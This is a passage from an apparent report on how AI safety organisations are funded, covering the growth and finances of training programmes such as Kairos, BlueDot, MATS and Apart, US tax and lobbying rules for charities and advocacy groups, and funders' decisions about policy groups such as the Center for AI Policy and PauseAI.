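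| AI Safety Camp | $60,000–300,000 a year | no figure | no figure |

### Two organisations that grew quickly

Coefficient Giving has committed $50 million over two years to Kairos, which has grown from three staff in January 2026 to 12 now. Kairos runs SPAR, which pairs beginners with research mentors, and Pathfinder, which supports university groups (Kairos, 2026). SPAR received 6,000 applications for its latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and Kairos expects to accept over 500 people. Kairos also runs workshops and a residency for people who want to manage projects rather than do research, and it plans to start an incubator for new organisations in 2027.

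Salaries don't yet account for most of Kairos's grant. Even if all 18 people it expects to employ by the end of the year earned $270,000, the highest salary it advertises, their pay would come to less than $5 million a year, a fifth of what the grant provides. The rest can go to programmes, new projects and further hiring. Kairos used to keep its costs per participant low, but it has decided to spend more on computing and to hire research managers for SPAR.

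BlueDot Impact grew from 6 to 20 people in six months and plans to reach about 50 within a year. According to Manifund, BlueDot moved its headquarters to San Francisco in 2026 and is building a campus there for more than 200 people. Its small grants at first mainly paid for computing power but later also covered events and other work, according to BlueDot's *We've given out $50,000 in rapid grants*. BlueDot's grants had reached $9.15 million by November 2026.

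Those grants are easier to cut than salaries or rent. If each of 50 employees cost $200,000 a year including taxes and benefits, BlueDot would need $10 million a year for staff alone. Coefficient's three-year grant from 2025 provides about $8.5 million a year, so BlueDot would need other money it has raised even if it stopped making grants.

### Apart's appeal in 2025

In spring 2025, Apart had eight full-time staff and enough money to last until June. It had raised about $680,000 in the previous 12 months and wanted $954,800 for the next 12, including $691,200 for staff pay.

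In explaining what had gone wrong, Apart Research said it had expected a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund because it had outperformed its last one. The fund manager who handled Apart's application rated it second-highest among those they reviewed, but the fund was short of money and turned it down because of its size. Open Philanthropy had also given less than Apart hoped. Apart had expanded on the assumption that its funding would keep growing as it had from 2022 to 2024.

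This helps explain why the Long-Term Future Fund made so few grants in 2025, even though it had money left when it closed in 2026.

Apart had several sources of income, including event sponsors, paid research collaborations, free computing power and several large research grants. But most of this income was tied to particular projects. For general support of its community work, Apart depended mostly on Open Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund and SFF. When two of these three funders gave less than Apart had hoped, the research grants couldn't pay for the rest of the organisation.

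Apart Research's public appeal started badly. With 21 days left, it had raised $346 on Manifund of the $10,000 it needed before it could collect anything. A donor who had given about $300 the previous December asked in *Why is Apart Research suddenly in dire need of funding?* whether Apart had lost grants, why it had no reserve and whether it had hired too fast.

Apart's targets included $120,000, which it said would keep it in existence but force it to cut staff and every programme, $238,700 for three months of research and events, and $477,400 to last until the end of the year. Regrantors and other donors on Manifund eventually gave about $135,000, which would cover less than two months of the full budget. Apart also raised money through its own website, so the total was probably higher.

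Apart Research survived, but at about half its former size. It announced a reorganisation, and by November it had about four full-time staff. Its chief executive, Esben Kran, became chairman and served as interim chief executive while the board looked for a successor. He was also building Seldon, a for-profit sister organisation. Apart still ran five hackathons in the months after the appeal, including one with BlueDot that had more than 1,000 participants.

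By autumn 2026 Apart was back to eight people, but they were doing different work. Apart Research's *About* page lists two research scientists, two evaluations engineers and an infrastructure engineer, and only two people with hackathon or fellowship roles in their titles. Apart now says its research focuses on harmful manipulation by AI. During the appeal, it had observed that groups with a single technical agenda found it easier to raise money, so the change may have been partly financial. It still runs training, and its next event, the *Agent Attribution Hackathon*, starts on 11 December.

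### Closures and transfers

Other programmes have nearly closed for lack of much smaller sums than Kairos receives in a month. Arkose, which advises experienced machine learning professionals on moving into AI safety, warned that it might close unless it raised $200,000 to fund another year. About half of the people it advised completed its survey, and 79% of those said their call with Arkose had sped up their involvement. If their answers are accurate, the calls helped at least 41% of everyone it advised in this way, which is a respectable result.

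Some programmes move from one organisation to another. Kairos took over SPAR and a series of career workshops called the Global Challenges Project, and BlueDot took over Coefficient's career grants. Others stop without a successor, at least for a while. The Future of Life Institute isn't accepting applications for its PhD fellowship in autumn 2026 while it reassesses the programme.

### Replacing $25 million a year

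If Coefficient didn't renew its grant, Kairos would need $25 million a year to continue at the same scale. If donors gave $690 each, roughly the average for Longview's public fund, Kairos would need about 36,000 of them every year, nearly 17 times as many as the fund attracted in more than three years. Even if they gave as much as MIRI's donors do, Kairos would need around 4,900, or 14 times as many as MIRI found in 2025.

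Other grantmakers couldn't easily fill the gap either. Kairos would need 40% of everything SFF recommended in its 2026 main round, which would leave less for SFF's other applicants. Donations of $690 each from 1,400 people could have covered Apart's smaller budget, but nobody has shown that small donors can support a training organisation the size of Kairos.

### Fees, sponsors and contracts

**Fees from participants** could cover a cheap event. Apart could charge $42 for a hackathon, though it would lose some of the people it most wants to reach. But if SPAR accepts 500 people in each of two rounds a year, it would have to charge each of them $25,000 to raise $25 million. MATS cut its stipend from $40 to $30 an hour for its winter 2023–24 programme after feedback from alumni, according to its retrospective. In a later survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend.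 A programme that stopped paying stipends would still fill its places, but mostly with people who had savings.

**Fees from other organisations** are more promising. Apart runs hackathons and fellowships on subjects its partners choose. METR, which tests what AI models can do, used one to get hundreds of test tasks written and to find people to hire. Employers could also pay a fee for each person they recruit. Kairos has identified about 80 people who took full-time jobs in AI safety after its programmes. A fee of $30,000 for each would have brought in $2.4 million, less than a tenth of what Kairos can now spend in a year. Many of the employers depend on grants themselves, so part of the fee would come from the same funders.

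**Company sponsorship** often comes as goods rather than cash. Lambda Labs gave $5,000 of computing power to each team in Apart's events. This saves a programme money on computing, but it can't pay the staff.

**University hosting** gives a new programme a respected name and a supply of students. MATS began as a collaboration with the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, but it still drew on philanthropy. Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety Support — SERI MATS Program* records that Open Philanthropy paid to support MATS's early cohorts.

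**Government contracts** can leave a surplus for other work. ALTER, an Israeli group working on AI policy and safety, had grants from Open Philanthropy and SFF's Speculators that it could spend only on AI policy. It also did paid work for ARIA, the British government's research agency, and RAND, an American think tank, and could spend that income on whatever it judged most useful (ALTER, 2025). But contracts take staff away from their own plans, and they suit a group with research to sell better than one that teaches beginners.

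Reserves are the simplest protection, but somebody has to pay for them. Forethought asked for $2.4 million to extend its basic budget by about six months. Six months of Kairos's spending would be $12.5 million, a quarter of its entire grant, and a funder might reasonably prefer to spend that on training.

None of these sources could replace a large grant to Kairos or MATS, but they could keep a group like Apart operating through a bad year.

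### Does the training work?

Better evidence of results would help training groups persuade new funders. The best-known figure is MATS's claim that 80% of its alumni work in AI safety or security. Kidd, who helps lead MATS, specifies that this covers people who took part before 2025. Even if the figure is accurate, it doesn't show how many alumni work in the field because of MATS.

Richards reports that 46% of alumni from the first four programmes replied to an earlier survey in 2024, and that 78% of those who replied were working on alignment. The true share could be anywhere from 36%, if everyone who didn't reply had left the field, to 90%, if they had all stayed. The 78% includes people doing independent research, who made up 29% of respondents, and some of them may have been looking for a job.

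MATS (2026) analysed a later survey with 123 responses and treated the results as an upper bound, because the people who chose to answer were probably its more successful alumni. The data also list all 18 respondents from the latest cohort covered as working at a leading AI company and 94% as working at an AI safety organisation, so either the categories overlap heavily or one of the figures is wrong.

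MATS also selects people who were already likely to succeed. About 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 programme and about 120 received offers. When scholars from the winter 2023–24 programme were asked what they would have done without MATS, 24% said independent alignment research without a mentor and 13% said independent alignment research with one. They could give several answers, so up to 37% might have been doing alignment research anyway.

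Suppose MATS trains 100 fellows at $27,000 each and 80 of them later work in AI safety. The cost appears to be about $34,000 per researcher. But if 60 of 100 equally good applicants whom MATS rejected also entered the field, MATS added only 20 people, at $135,000 each. If equally good candidates would otherwise have filled half of those 20 jobs, the cost per added researcher doubles to $270,000.

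None of the 17 programmes in Thomas-Walters's audit has published a comparison group, so nobody knows how many graduates found roles because of the training. BlueDot reports that 25% of its graduates find "impactful roles" within six months but doesn't define the term. The Talos Fellowship, which prepares people for AI policy careers in Europe, does give the counts behind its placement rate, 58 of 83 alumni, but only in an appeal for donations.

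There is evidence that MATS changed some careers. In its alumni survey, 78% of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. Marius Hobbhahn said the same of Apollo Research, the testing organisation he leads. These are participants' own guesses, and "possibly" can mean a small chance, but a few new organisations could justify the cost of many fellows who would have succeeded anyway.

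In reply to the audit, Kidd said that MATS mainly tries to get talented people into the field sooner, and that he expects transformative systems within a few years. Speed is a real benefit, but measuring it also requires a comparison. Kidd added that Coefficient has investigated MATS's results in detail several times. Coefficient hasn't published those studies, so other donors can't use them to decide.

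Thomas-Walters proposes a cheap test. Programmes already score their applicants, so a researcher could compare where people just above and just below the cutoff work 18 months later. The two groups should be similar apart from the training. This would be harder at MATS, because the score only decides which 600 or so applicants can apply to mentors. The mentors then choose about 120 of them, so few people just above the cutoff get in. Comparing each mentor's last accepted fellows with the first people on the waiting list would work better, but several programmes would have to combine their data to get enough people.

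AI Safety Camp, one of the least-funded programmes in the audit, is the only one that commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. Kidd thinks it did so because it was struggling to raise money, while richer programmes had no strong reason to. If he is right, Coefficient could give them one by asking for comparison data before it renews its largest grants.

### The next renewal

Kairos's grant will run out in 2028 if it lasts the planned two years, and Kairos should have results to show by then. It used to think its most promising participants needed one to three years to start contributing, and now thinks they need five to nine months. This is Kairos's own estimate and covers only the strongest participants, roughly the top tenth in SPAR. If the new estimate is even roughly right, two years is long enough to train several cohorts and see what they go on to do.

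Kairos's record so far would not justify its new budget. If $50 million produced only another 80 placements, each would cost $625,000. Kairos expects far more placements, and some of the money will go to projects with other aims, but it needs much better evidence than the "shallow retrospective" behind the figure of 80.

The effects of a large funding cut would depend on how the money had been spent. People would keep their skills, and other groups could use the database of candidates that Kairos is building, but stipends, rented space and staff would have to be cut. If Coefficient renewed at half the current rate, or $12.5 million a year, Kairos could keep a team of 18 and shrink its programmes. If it had hired 60 people at $250,000 each, the grant wouldn't cover their salaries.

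Graduates of training programmes also need funded jobs. Weronika Żurek, whose review the audit cites, estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026. If 500 of them, a quarter of the lower estimate, took nonprofit jobs costing $200,000 a year each, employers would need another $100 million annually. Coefficient funds many of those employers as well as the training, so if it cut back, programmes would close at the same time as their graduates' job offers disappeared.

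Some participants are already taking large risks on the assumption that they will find jobs in AI safety. Kairos reports that people have dropped out of university or left well-paid jobs to move into the field. Coefficient could reduce that risk by deciding on renewals a year before a grant ends. If a grant won't be renewed, Kairos could then stop recruiting in time, instead of training another 500 people for jobs that nobody can fund.

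## US tax and lobbying rules that limit who can fund what

The source of a group's money matters more if it lobbies Congress for a law on AI than if it runs a training programme, which can use almost any donor's money in the same way. American tax law limits how much a charity may lobby and stops private foundations from paying for lobbying directly. A charity can also lose its right to lobby if too much of its money comes from one donor. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, enforces these rules.

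### Three kinds of organisation

American nonprofits are known by the section of the tax code that covers them. A 501(c)(3) is a charity, and a 501(c)(4) is a "social welfare" organisation, the usual form for an advocacy group. A 527 is a political body, which the IRS defines to include parties, candidates' campaign committees and political action committees. The table combines an IRS chart, *Common Tax Law Restrictions on Activities of Exempt Organizations* (2009), with *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (Chung, 2025), a fuller account written for Congress.

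| | Charity, 501(c)(3) | Advocacy organisation, 501(c)(4) | Political committee, 527 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax-deductible gifts | Yes | Generally no | No |
| Lobbying | Limited | Unlimited, if it serves the organisation's purpose | Limited |
| Supporting candidates | Forbidden | Allowed, but not as the main activity | Allowed |
| Names of large donors | Reported to the IRS, and public only for private foundations | Kept on file for the IRS to inspect | Most committees file regular reports of contributions |

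If the deduction saves a donor 35 cents in tax on each dollar, a $1 million gift to a charity costs the donor $650,000, while the same gift to an advocacy organisation costs the full $1 million. It therefore makes sense to fund research and education through a charity and keep the advocacy organisation for work that a charity can't do. When the Supreme Court upheld the limit on charities' lobbying in 1983, it noted that an advocacy group could do this by setting up a separate charity for its non-lobbying work.

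Someone who puts a fortune into a private foundation gets the tax deduction immediately but can't later use that money for a lobbying campaign, so donors have to decide early whether they want to fund lobbying.

A charity can break the ban on supporting candidates without endorsing anyone. According to Chung, a voter guide may count as biased if it covers only the issues that matter to the organisation. A charity that rated candidates only on AI policy would therefore risk losing its tax exemption.

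An advocacy organisation has more freedom to do election work, but the exact limit is unclear. The IRS has long allowed such work if it isn't the organisation's primary activity. In 2024 a federal appeals court applied a test that may be stricter, under which an organisation can't have any substantial purpose outside social welfare. An advocacy organisation that spends money on elections pays 21% tax on that spending or on its net investment income, whichever is smaller. If it spent $1 million on a campaign and had $50,000 of net investment income, it would owe $10,500.

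### What counts as lobbying

For a charity, lobbying means trying to influence legislation. Pressing a government department for stricter regulations doesn't count, as the IRS (2004) confirmed in a letter answering a charity's questions. An AI governance group can therefore do a great deal of policy work without using any of its lobbying allowance.

The IRS's *Instructions for Schedule C (Form 990)* (2025) distinguishes direct lobbying from grassroots lobbying. Direct lobbying means expressing a view on specific legislation to legislators or their staff. Grassroots lobbying means expressing a view on specific legislation to the public and encouraging people to act on it, for example by contacting their senators or signing a petition.

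Research is exempt, even if it takes a side, as long as it sets out the facts fully and fairly enough for readers to reach their own conclusions. For example, a think tank could publish a careful study of a bill to license AI developers and recommend that Congress pass it. Replying to a committee's written request for technical advice is also exempt.

These definitions apply to charities that choose the spending test described below. The definition is looser for other charities. Chung cites a court case in which general appeals to the public counted as lobbying even though they named no bill.

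### How much a charity may lobby

By default, lobbying must not be a "substantial part" of a charity's activities. No law sets a numerical threshold for "substantial". Courts have accepted lobbying that took between 5% and 20% of a charity's spending, but they also consider how much time the lobbying takes and how central it is to the charity's purpose.

A charity can avoid this uncertainty by filing a one-off form to choose the spending test instead. The IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* gives the overall limits, and Chung gives the lower limits for grassroots lobbying.

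| Yearly spending on the charity's purposes | Share it may spend on all lobbying | Share it may spend on appeals to the public |
|---|---|---|
| First $500,000 | 20% | 5% |
| Next $500,000 | 15% | 3.75% |
| Next $500,000 | 10% | 2.5% |
| Everything above $1.5 million | 5% | 1.25% |
| **Maximum** | **$1 million** | **$250,000** |

A charity that spends $3 million a year may use up to $300,000 of it for lobbying. Up to a quarter of that $300,000, or $75,000, may go on appeals to the public.

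A charity with a $300,000 annual lobbying limit that spent $340,000 would pay a 25% tax on the extra $40,000, or $10,000. It would lose its tax exemption only if its spending over four years averaged more than 150% of either its overall lobbying limit or its separate limit on appeals to the public. If the charity stayed the same size, that would mean spending more than $450,000 a year on all lobbying or $112,500 on appeals to the public.

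The limits let small charities spend a larger share of their budgets on lobbying. A group with a $500,000 budget may spend a fifth of it, and the $3 million charity a tenth. The allowance reaches its maximum at a budget of $17 million, so a group that grew from $17 million to $50 million could spend no more on lobbying than before, and its allowance would fall from 6% of its budget to 2%. Splitting into several charities under the same control would not raise the limit, because the IRS treats affiliated groups as one.

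Chung cites an estimate from 2012 that fewer than 2% of eligible charities had chosen the spending test. Not choosing it looks like a mistake for a small campaigning charity, because the limits are clear and generous, and they apply to money, so unpaid volunteers can lobby while using little of the allowance. A very large charity has more reason to hesitate, because a court might accept lobbying expenditure of 5% of its budget under the default test, which is $2.5 million for a charity with a $50 million budget. However, the charity would find out only if somebody challenged the spending.

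### What a private foundation may pay for

A private foundation, such as the Good Ventures Foundation, is a charity whose money comes from a few sources, often one family. It pays a 20% tax on any money it spends on lobbying, and a further 100% if it fails to correct the mistake in time. Managers who knowingly approve the spending can owe tax personally.

The same taxes apply if a foundation earmarks a grant for lobbying, which the IRS defines as agreeing, orally or in writing, that the recipient will use it to lobby. Without such an agreement, a foundation may give general support to a public charity that lobbies. In an example from the IRS's *General support grants to public charities*, a charity tells a foundation that it tries to influence state laws on mental health. The foundation owes no tax even if the charity later uses the grant for that work.

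The $3 million charity could therefore get its entire budget from foundations' general support and still spend $300,000 on lobbying. If the foundations gave only grants restricted to research, it would have to raise the $300,000 elsewhere.

A foundation can also fund a project that includes some lobbying, as long as its grant is no larger than the project's non-lobbying budget. If a $500,000 project budgets $100,000 for lobbying, one foundation may give up to $400,000. The limit applies to each foundation separately, so two foundations could give $250,000 each and cover the whole project. According to the IRS letter, a foundation need not worry about whether the rest of the money comes from other private foundations.

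Alliance for Justice's *The Project Grant Rule* (2023) therefore tells charities to find several funders for such projects. Unusually, one foundation's money can't simply replace another's here. The first foundation isn't allowed to cover the last $100,000 with a project grant, even if it wants to. It could give general support instead, but a cautious foundation may not want to.

The charity also has to budget honestly. If it spends more on lobbying than it budgeted, the foundation owes no tax for that year. But the foundation then has reason to doubt the next budget, and if the charity overspends on lobbying again, the second year's payment can be taxable.

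Grants to advocacy organisations come with more conditions. Under the IRS's *IRC Section 4945(h)*, a foundation must look into the organisation beforehand, collect yearly reports from it and report the grant to the IRS. The recipient must promise in writing not to lobby with the money, so the foundation can pay for its research but not for its campaign to pass a bill.

Other funders face looser rules. A public charity may earmark grants for lobbying if it counts them towards its own lobbying limit, which is at most $1 million a year under the spending test. Individuals can give as much as they like to an advocacy organisation, but they can't deduct the gift from their taxes. These differences help explain why Coefficient Giving pays its grants through several legal entities.

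### The public-support test

Most charities that rely on donations must show that the public supports them, or they become private foundations. Under the IRS's *Instructions for Schedule A (Form 990)* (2025), at least a third of a charity's support over five years must come from the public, government or other public charities. Gifts from any one person, company or private foundation count as public support only up to 2% of the charity's total support, and a married couple counts as one donor.

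Suppose a charity received $10 million over five years. One private foundation gave $8 million, and many other donors gave $2 million in total, none of them more than $200,000. The 2% cap is $200,000, so only that much of the foundation's money counts as public support. Total public support is $2.2 million, or 22%, which is less than a third.

| Who gave the $8 million | Amount of it that counts | Other donors | Public support |
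|---|---|---|---|
| A private foundation | $200,000 | $2 million | 22% |
| A publicly supported charity | $8 million | $2 million | 100% |

The cap doesn't apply to money from a publicly supported charity. That charity must pass the test itself, so the law treats its grants as indirect public support. According to Public Counsel's *Public Support Test 2020* (2025), the cap still applies if the original donor earmarked the money for the recipient. Gifts from donor-advised funds generally count in full because the money legally belongs to the host charity.

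The public support test classifies money by its immediate donor, not its original source, so a charity can pass with 100% public support while depending on one very rich person. "Publicly supported" status is therefore weak evidence that an organisation has many ultimate donors.

The charity at 22% may still qualify, because a charity with at least 10% public support can do so by showing that the facts and circumstances make it a public organisation. The IRS looks at whether it continually seeks money from the public, whether its board represents the public's interests and whether it provides services directly to the public. A research group that publishes its work freely but has never run a fundraiser would find it harder to qualify than one with a yearly appeal.

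To reach a third without the fallback, the charity would need another $1.65 million from small donors over the same five years, or about 320 gifts the size of MIRI's average in 2025. In general, a charity can get up to about 69% of its support from one private foundation before it fails the one-third test, and up to 92% before it also fails the fallback. A group therefore has a legal reason to limit one funder's share, besides any wish to be independent.

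A charity that got 96% of its support from one private foundation could count at most 6% of its support as public, so it would fail both public support tests. Epoch AI gets 96% of its listed gifts from Coefficient, but whether it passes depends on which of Coefficient's funding entities sent the money.

### When the test applies

A new charity doesn't have to pass the public support test in its first five years, so a single foundation can provide all its funding during that time. A charity founded in 2026 would first report a result for 2031. After that, passing in one year also qualifies a charity for the next. A charity that fails two years in a row may become a private foundation from the start of the second year, according to the IRS's *Implementation of Form 990* (2011).

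Large multi-year grants can cause problems with the public support test sooner than a charity expects. Accrual accounting records income when a funder promises it, so almost the whole value of a three-year grant counts in the first year. That amount then stays in the calculation for five years, even if the charity has spent the money by the end of the third.

A charity may exclude an "unusual grant" from this calculation. This is a large, unexpected gift from an outsider attracted by the charity's public support. Regular funding from the same foundation is unlikely to qualify. The accountancy firm EY (2025), describing a recent IRS ruling, lists reliance on such grants for running costs as a point against the charity. Excluding a large gift also lowers the cap. Without the $8 million, the charity in the example would have $2 million of support and a cap of $40,000, which some of its other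 donors might exceed.

The IRS's *Exempt organizations annual reporting requirements* describes a second test, which counts both donations and fees from activities related to the charity's purpose. This test could suit charities that earn money from their work, such as a training programme that charges employers.

Failing the public support test would hurt a governance group most, because as a private foundation it would lose its lobbying allowance and owe the 20% tax on any lobbying it did. Other foundations would have to supervise their grants to it as closely as grants to an advocacy organisation. A group that relied too heavily on one foundation could lose its freedom to lobby even if that foundation had never interfered.

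### The rules in Britain

England and Wales have no public-support test, so a charity there can depend on one donor indefinitely. Nor is there a percentage limit on lobbying. A charity may campaign to change the law if this serves its charitable purpose, as long as political activity doesn't become its only continuing activity. It may not support a party or candidate. Within those limits, a British grantmaking charity can pay openly for a lobbying campaign, which an American private foundation can't do. (The European Union leaves charitable status to its member states, so the rules there vary.)

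American foundations must follow American rules even when they give abroad. Unless a foundation can establish that a British charity is equivalent to an American public charity, it needs a written promise from the charity not to lobby, as it would from an American advocacy organisation. These checks are probably one reason Coefficient's payments take longer to reach foreign nonprofits than American ones.

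## What funders' decisions did to communications and governance groups

A policy group may be better off refusing a donor's money even where the law lets that donor pay for policy work, because lawmakers, officials and journalists look up who paid. A think tank that briefs Republican senators, for example, may lose its audience if most of its budget comes from a donor those senators distrust. The source of funding matters less for technical training, since a course for engineers is worth much the same whoever pays for it.

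### Why policy money is harder to replace

In October 2025, while appealing for more donors to join it, Coefficient Giving argued that money is "less fungible in policy work" than in direct services, and that advocates benefit from funders who visibly fit their political setting. For example, a right-of-centre group does better with right-of-centre funders, and a group working on European policy does better with European ones.

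Suppose a conservative group raises $1 million a year from conservative donors, which pays for 200 meetings with Republican offices. A liberal foundation offers another $500,000, enough for 100 more. If a tenth of the offices stop seeing the group when they learn about the gift, it still holds 270 meetings. If four in ten stop, it holds only 180, and the extra money has made it less effective. If a third stop, it holds 200, the same number as without the gift.

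A conservative donor who gives the same $500,000 does not displace the foundation's money, because the foundation could not have done the job. In most other AI safety work, a second donor has to worry that the large funder would have paid anyway.

Coefficient added that some conservative groups capable of influential work on AI policy "may not be a good fit for Good Ventures". This could mean that association with Good Ventures would hurt the groups, or that Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna don't want to fund them. If the association would hurt them, the groups need other donors permanently. If the couple don't want to fund them, that could change, and it partly did that same month, when Good Ventures agreed to consider more right-of-centre AI policy grants.

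Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient (lukeprog on the Effective Altruism Forum) argued in 2024 that his team had spent years looking for right-of-centre policy work to fund and was held back by a shortage of promising opportunities, not of money. He urged anyone who wanted to start such a group to apply. But a funder's reputation can reduce the number of applicants, because a conservative who expects the field's largest funder to reject them has little reason to leave a job and apply.

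Moskovitz's money has since reached at least one such group. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists $785,000 from him and $254,000 from Jaan Tallinn in 2026 for the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-of-centre think tank. Evidently not every conservative group thinks the harm of being associated with him outweighs the benefit of his money.

Funders have also changed how they give, to protect the groups' credibility. In policy work, Coefficient usually advises donors on separate gifts instead of pooling their money in one fund. Manifund reports that the Astralis Foundation takes no money from major AI companies or their employees, from governments, or from political parties active in AI policy. In October 2026 Coefficient announced that it and Good Ventures would by default give away any shares they acquire by investing in AI and biosecurity companies. The shares would go to the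 Against Malaria Foundation, so that neither funder profits from a company affected by the policies it supports.

Advising separate donors fixes only the visible part of the problem. If Coefficient recommends a Berlin think tank to a German donor, the think tank can truthfully name a German funder, even though an American grantmaker chose the think tank. A journalist who discovers the recommendation may write a more damaging story than if Coefficient had paid openly. And if Coefficient's staff lose confidence in the think tank, the German donor may leave too.

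### The Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) lobbied Congress for strict AI safety laws. Its model bill would have required independent audits of the most advanced AI systems and created a government office with the power to block their release. CAIP was a 501(c)(4) advocacy organisation, so it could lobby freely, but its donors got no tax deduction.

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) began in June 2023 with four volunteers and had ten staff by January 2025. In an appeal in May 2025, its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, reported 406 meetings with congressional staff and 46 appearances in the news media. Three congressional offices had accepted CAIP's changes to their draft bills, though none of those bills passed.

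CAIP needed $1.6 million a year and had $150,000 left, enough for about five weeks. Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic, the Long-Term Future Fund, Manifund and MIRI had all failed to provide money when asked. So had the writer Scott Alexander and JueYan Zhang, founder of the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. Green-Lowe wrote that funding had suddenly dropped by over 50%. A year earlier, several donors had written six-figure cheques after half an hour on Zoom. At that time, recruiting an employee took him about 80 hours, and raising the money for a year's salary took one hour.

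The remaining funding options for the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) were too slow or too uncertain. The Future of Life Institute would not announce its grants until June. The Survival and Flourishing Fund would probably not pay before September, and it had just announced limits on grants to 501(c)(4) organisations. A private donor had promised money to a partner charity, but the charity was still waiting for the tax authorities. A reserve of $800,000 would have kept CAIP running until the autumn, but it had hired on the assumption that money would stay easy to find. Soon afterwards, CAIP's *AI Policy Weekly #77* announced that the organisation was winding down. In its last normal week, the staff finished estimating what their model bill would cost companies and the government.

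Green-Lowe then published some of the refusals, along with a long criticism of the grantmakers. He estimated that American AI governance had three researchers for every advocate, and that the funders' teams had four people with an academic background for every one with political experience. By his count, almost none of the funders' staff had awarded grants at a mainstream foundation. He had spent five years running grant competitions for homelessness services, where applicants knew in advance how many points each result would earn. He complained that the AI safety funders never told CAIP what it had to achieve or how far short it had fallen.

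When Open Philanthropy refused to fund CAIP, it praised the group's work on policy ideas but doubted its political skills and thought its lobbying record was too weak. It also said that the bar for 501(c)(4) groups was especially high, because political sensitivities and the tax rules left few donors willing to fund them. One manager at the Long-Term Future Fund told Green-Lowe that no functioning fund had formal criteria. Another had once liked the idea of scoring projects by how much they reduced the risk of catastrophe, but had come to think such estimates were too hard to get right. A grantmaker warned that published targets would encourage groups to hold hundreds of pointless meetings.

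CAIP also had problems of its own making. It hired too quickly and put some people in jobs that didn't suit them, and two early team members left after disagreements about its direction. Several people familiar with the funders told a former employee who was trying to explain the closure that these problems mattered more than any general dislike of advocacy.

A points system would probably not have saved CAIP, because the main disagreement was about political judgement, which is hard to score. Green-Lowe's complaint about timing is stronger. If funders had told him in 2023 what a lobbying group must show to have its funding renewed, he could have hired fewer people or turned down the job. Writing a clear standard would have taken the funders a few days, and they had put roughly $2 million into CAIP without one.

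The number of refusals is also weaker evidence against CAIP than it seems. Some funders told Green-Lowe that they had heard from third parties that CAIP wasn't worth funding. If several of them asked the same few people in Washington, CAIP may have failed only one or two real assessments. The funders also had different doubts. Open Philanthropy wanted more political skill, while a manager at the Long-Term Future Fund worried that CAIP was blurring the distinction between the risk of human extinction and everyday AI failures to win influence. Green-Lowe denied this and pointed to three articles in which CAIP had discussed extinction risk openly.

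Becoming a charity would not have solved CAIP's problem. Under the spending test, a charity of its size could have spent only $230,000 a year on lobbying, about 14% of its budget.

In principle, small donors were a more realistic alternative, since about 310 gifts of the average size MIRI received in 2025 would have funded CAIP for a year. But MIRI had spent more than a decade building up its supporters, and CAIP gave itself 30 days to raise the money.

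### PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute

PauseAI US has also said that funders turned it down. When it appealed to the public, a prospective donor asked what reasons SFF and the others had given, because a refusal from a well-informed funder might be a warning. PauseAI US couldn't answer. It had passed SFF's first stage and was entitled to feedback, but hadn't received any. An unexplained refusal can therefore also deter other donors, who may read something into it that the funder never meant.

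In the same discussion, people suggested that donors with investments in AI companies might avoid groups that want to slow those companies down. SFF's 2026 round is evidence against the broadest version of this theory. Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, gave PauseAI Global $1,017,000, and Moskovitz gave it another $480,000. Together, that is about 60 times the €21,000 that PauseAI had sought from its supporters to pay its volunteers in 2026. PauseAI US, a separate organisation, isn't on SFF's 2026 list, but the list doesn't show whether it applied.

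FLI has moved towards communications work and now pays online creators to make videos and other material about AI. It has also paused its PhD fellowship, though the two decisions may be unrelated. FLI has funded Encode, a campaign group that co-sponsored a Californian AI safety bill, although FLI rarely supports other groups' 501(c)(4) work.

FLI's eight grants in 2025 averaged $885,000, so a single grant can make up most of a small group's budget. The pause in FLI's fellowship meant that a student who planned to start an AI safety doctorate this autumn had to find other funding, choose another subject or wait. FLI has not promised that the fellowship will return.

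### SFF's attempt to limit advocacy

Tallinn's published priorities for SFF include liability laws, labelling requirements, speed limits and off-switches for AI. Someone has to persuade legislators to adopt these measures, yet in 2026 SFF tried to stop advocacy projects from taking a large fraction of its money. *SFF is very suboptimal*, written by an SFF evaluator, argued that the new eligibility policies were confusing, wasted evaluators' time, left several groups of people unsure where they stood, and could cause SFF to miss good grants.

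SFF's worry seems to have been specific to AI advocacy, since in the same year it invited applications for "policy advocacy" on climate change and "legislative advocacy" for animals.

The limits did not keep policy and communications groups out of the main round. The table shows nine that SFF recommended for funding.

| Organisation | What it does | Tallinn, $ | Moskovitz, $ | Matching pledge, $ |
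|---|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI Global | Campaigns for a halt to the most powerful AI | 1,017,000 | 480,000 | – |
| AI Futures Project | Forecasts how AI may develop | 1,305,000 | – | – |
| Foundation for American Innovation | Right-of-centre think tank | 254,000 | 785,000 | – |
| Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology | Legal work on technological risk | 287,000 | 553,000 | 172,000 |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | Policy research | 552,000 | – | 274,000 |
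| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | Supports journalists who cover AI | 807,000 | – | – |
| Center for AI Safety | Research and advocacy | 135,000 | – | 357,000 |
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | Policy research | 10,000 | 465,000 | – |
| Institute for Family Studies | Conservative research on family policy | 295,000 | – | – |

These nine could receive up to $7.7 million, about 12% of the round. The blanks in Moskovitz's column may only mean that the evaluators he trusted most preferred other applicants, so they aren't evidence that he objected to anyone.

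The AI Policy Institute was recommended for $1,635,000 in 2025 but isn't on the 2026 list of recommendations. The list doesn't include reasons. The institute may not have applied, the evaluators may have preferred others, or Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), the company that runs the rounds, may have objected.

### A panel that seemed to have a veto

SFC can decline to process a grant that evaluators recommend. It treats this as part of its basic freedom to act or not, and does so mainly when it thinks a grant's possible harms outweigh its benefits. According to Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026), SFC wanted outside advice on the most disputed cases. It invited organisations it had worked with or recommended for funding, and nine joined. SFC asked them to review 30–35 proposals and support, oppose or abstain on each.

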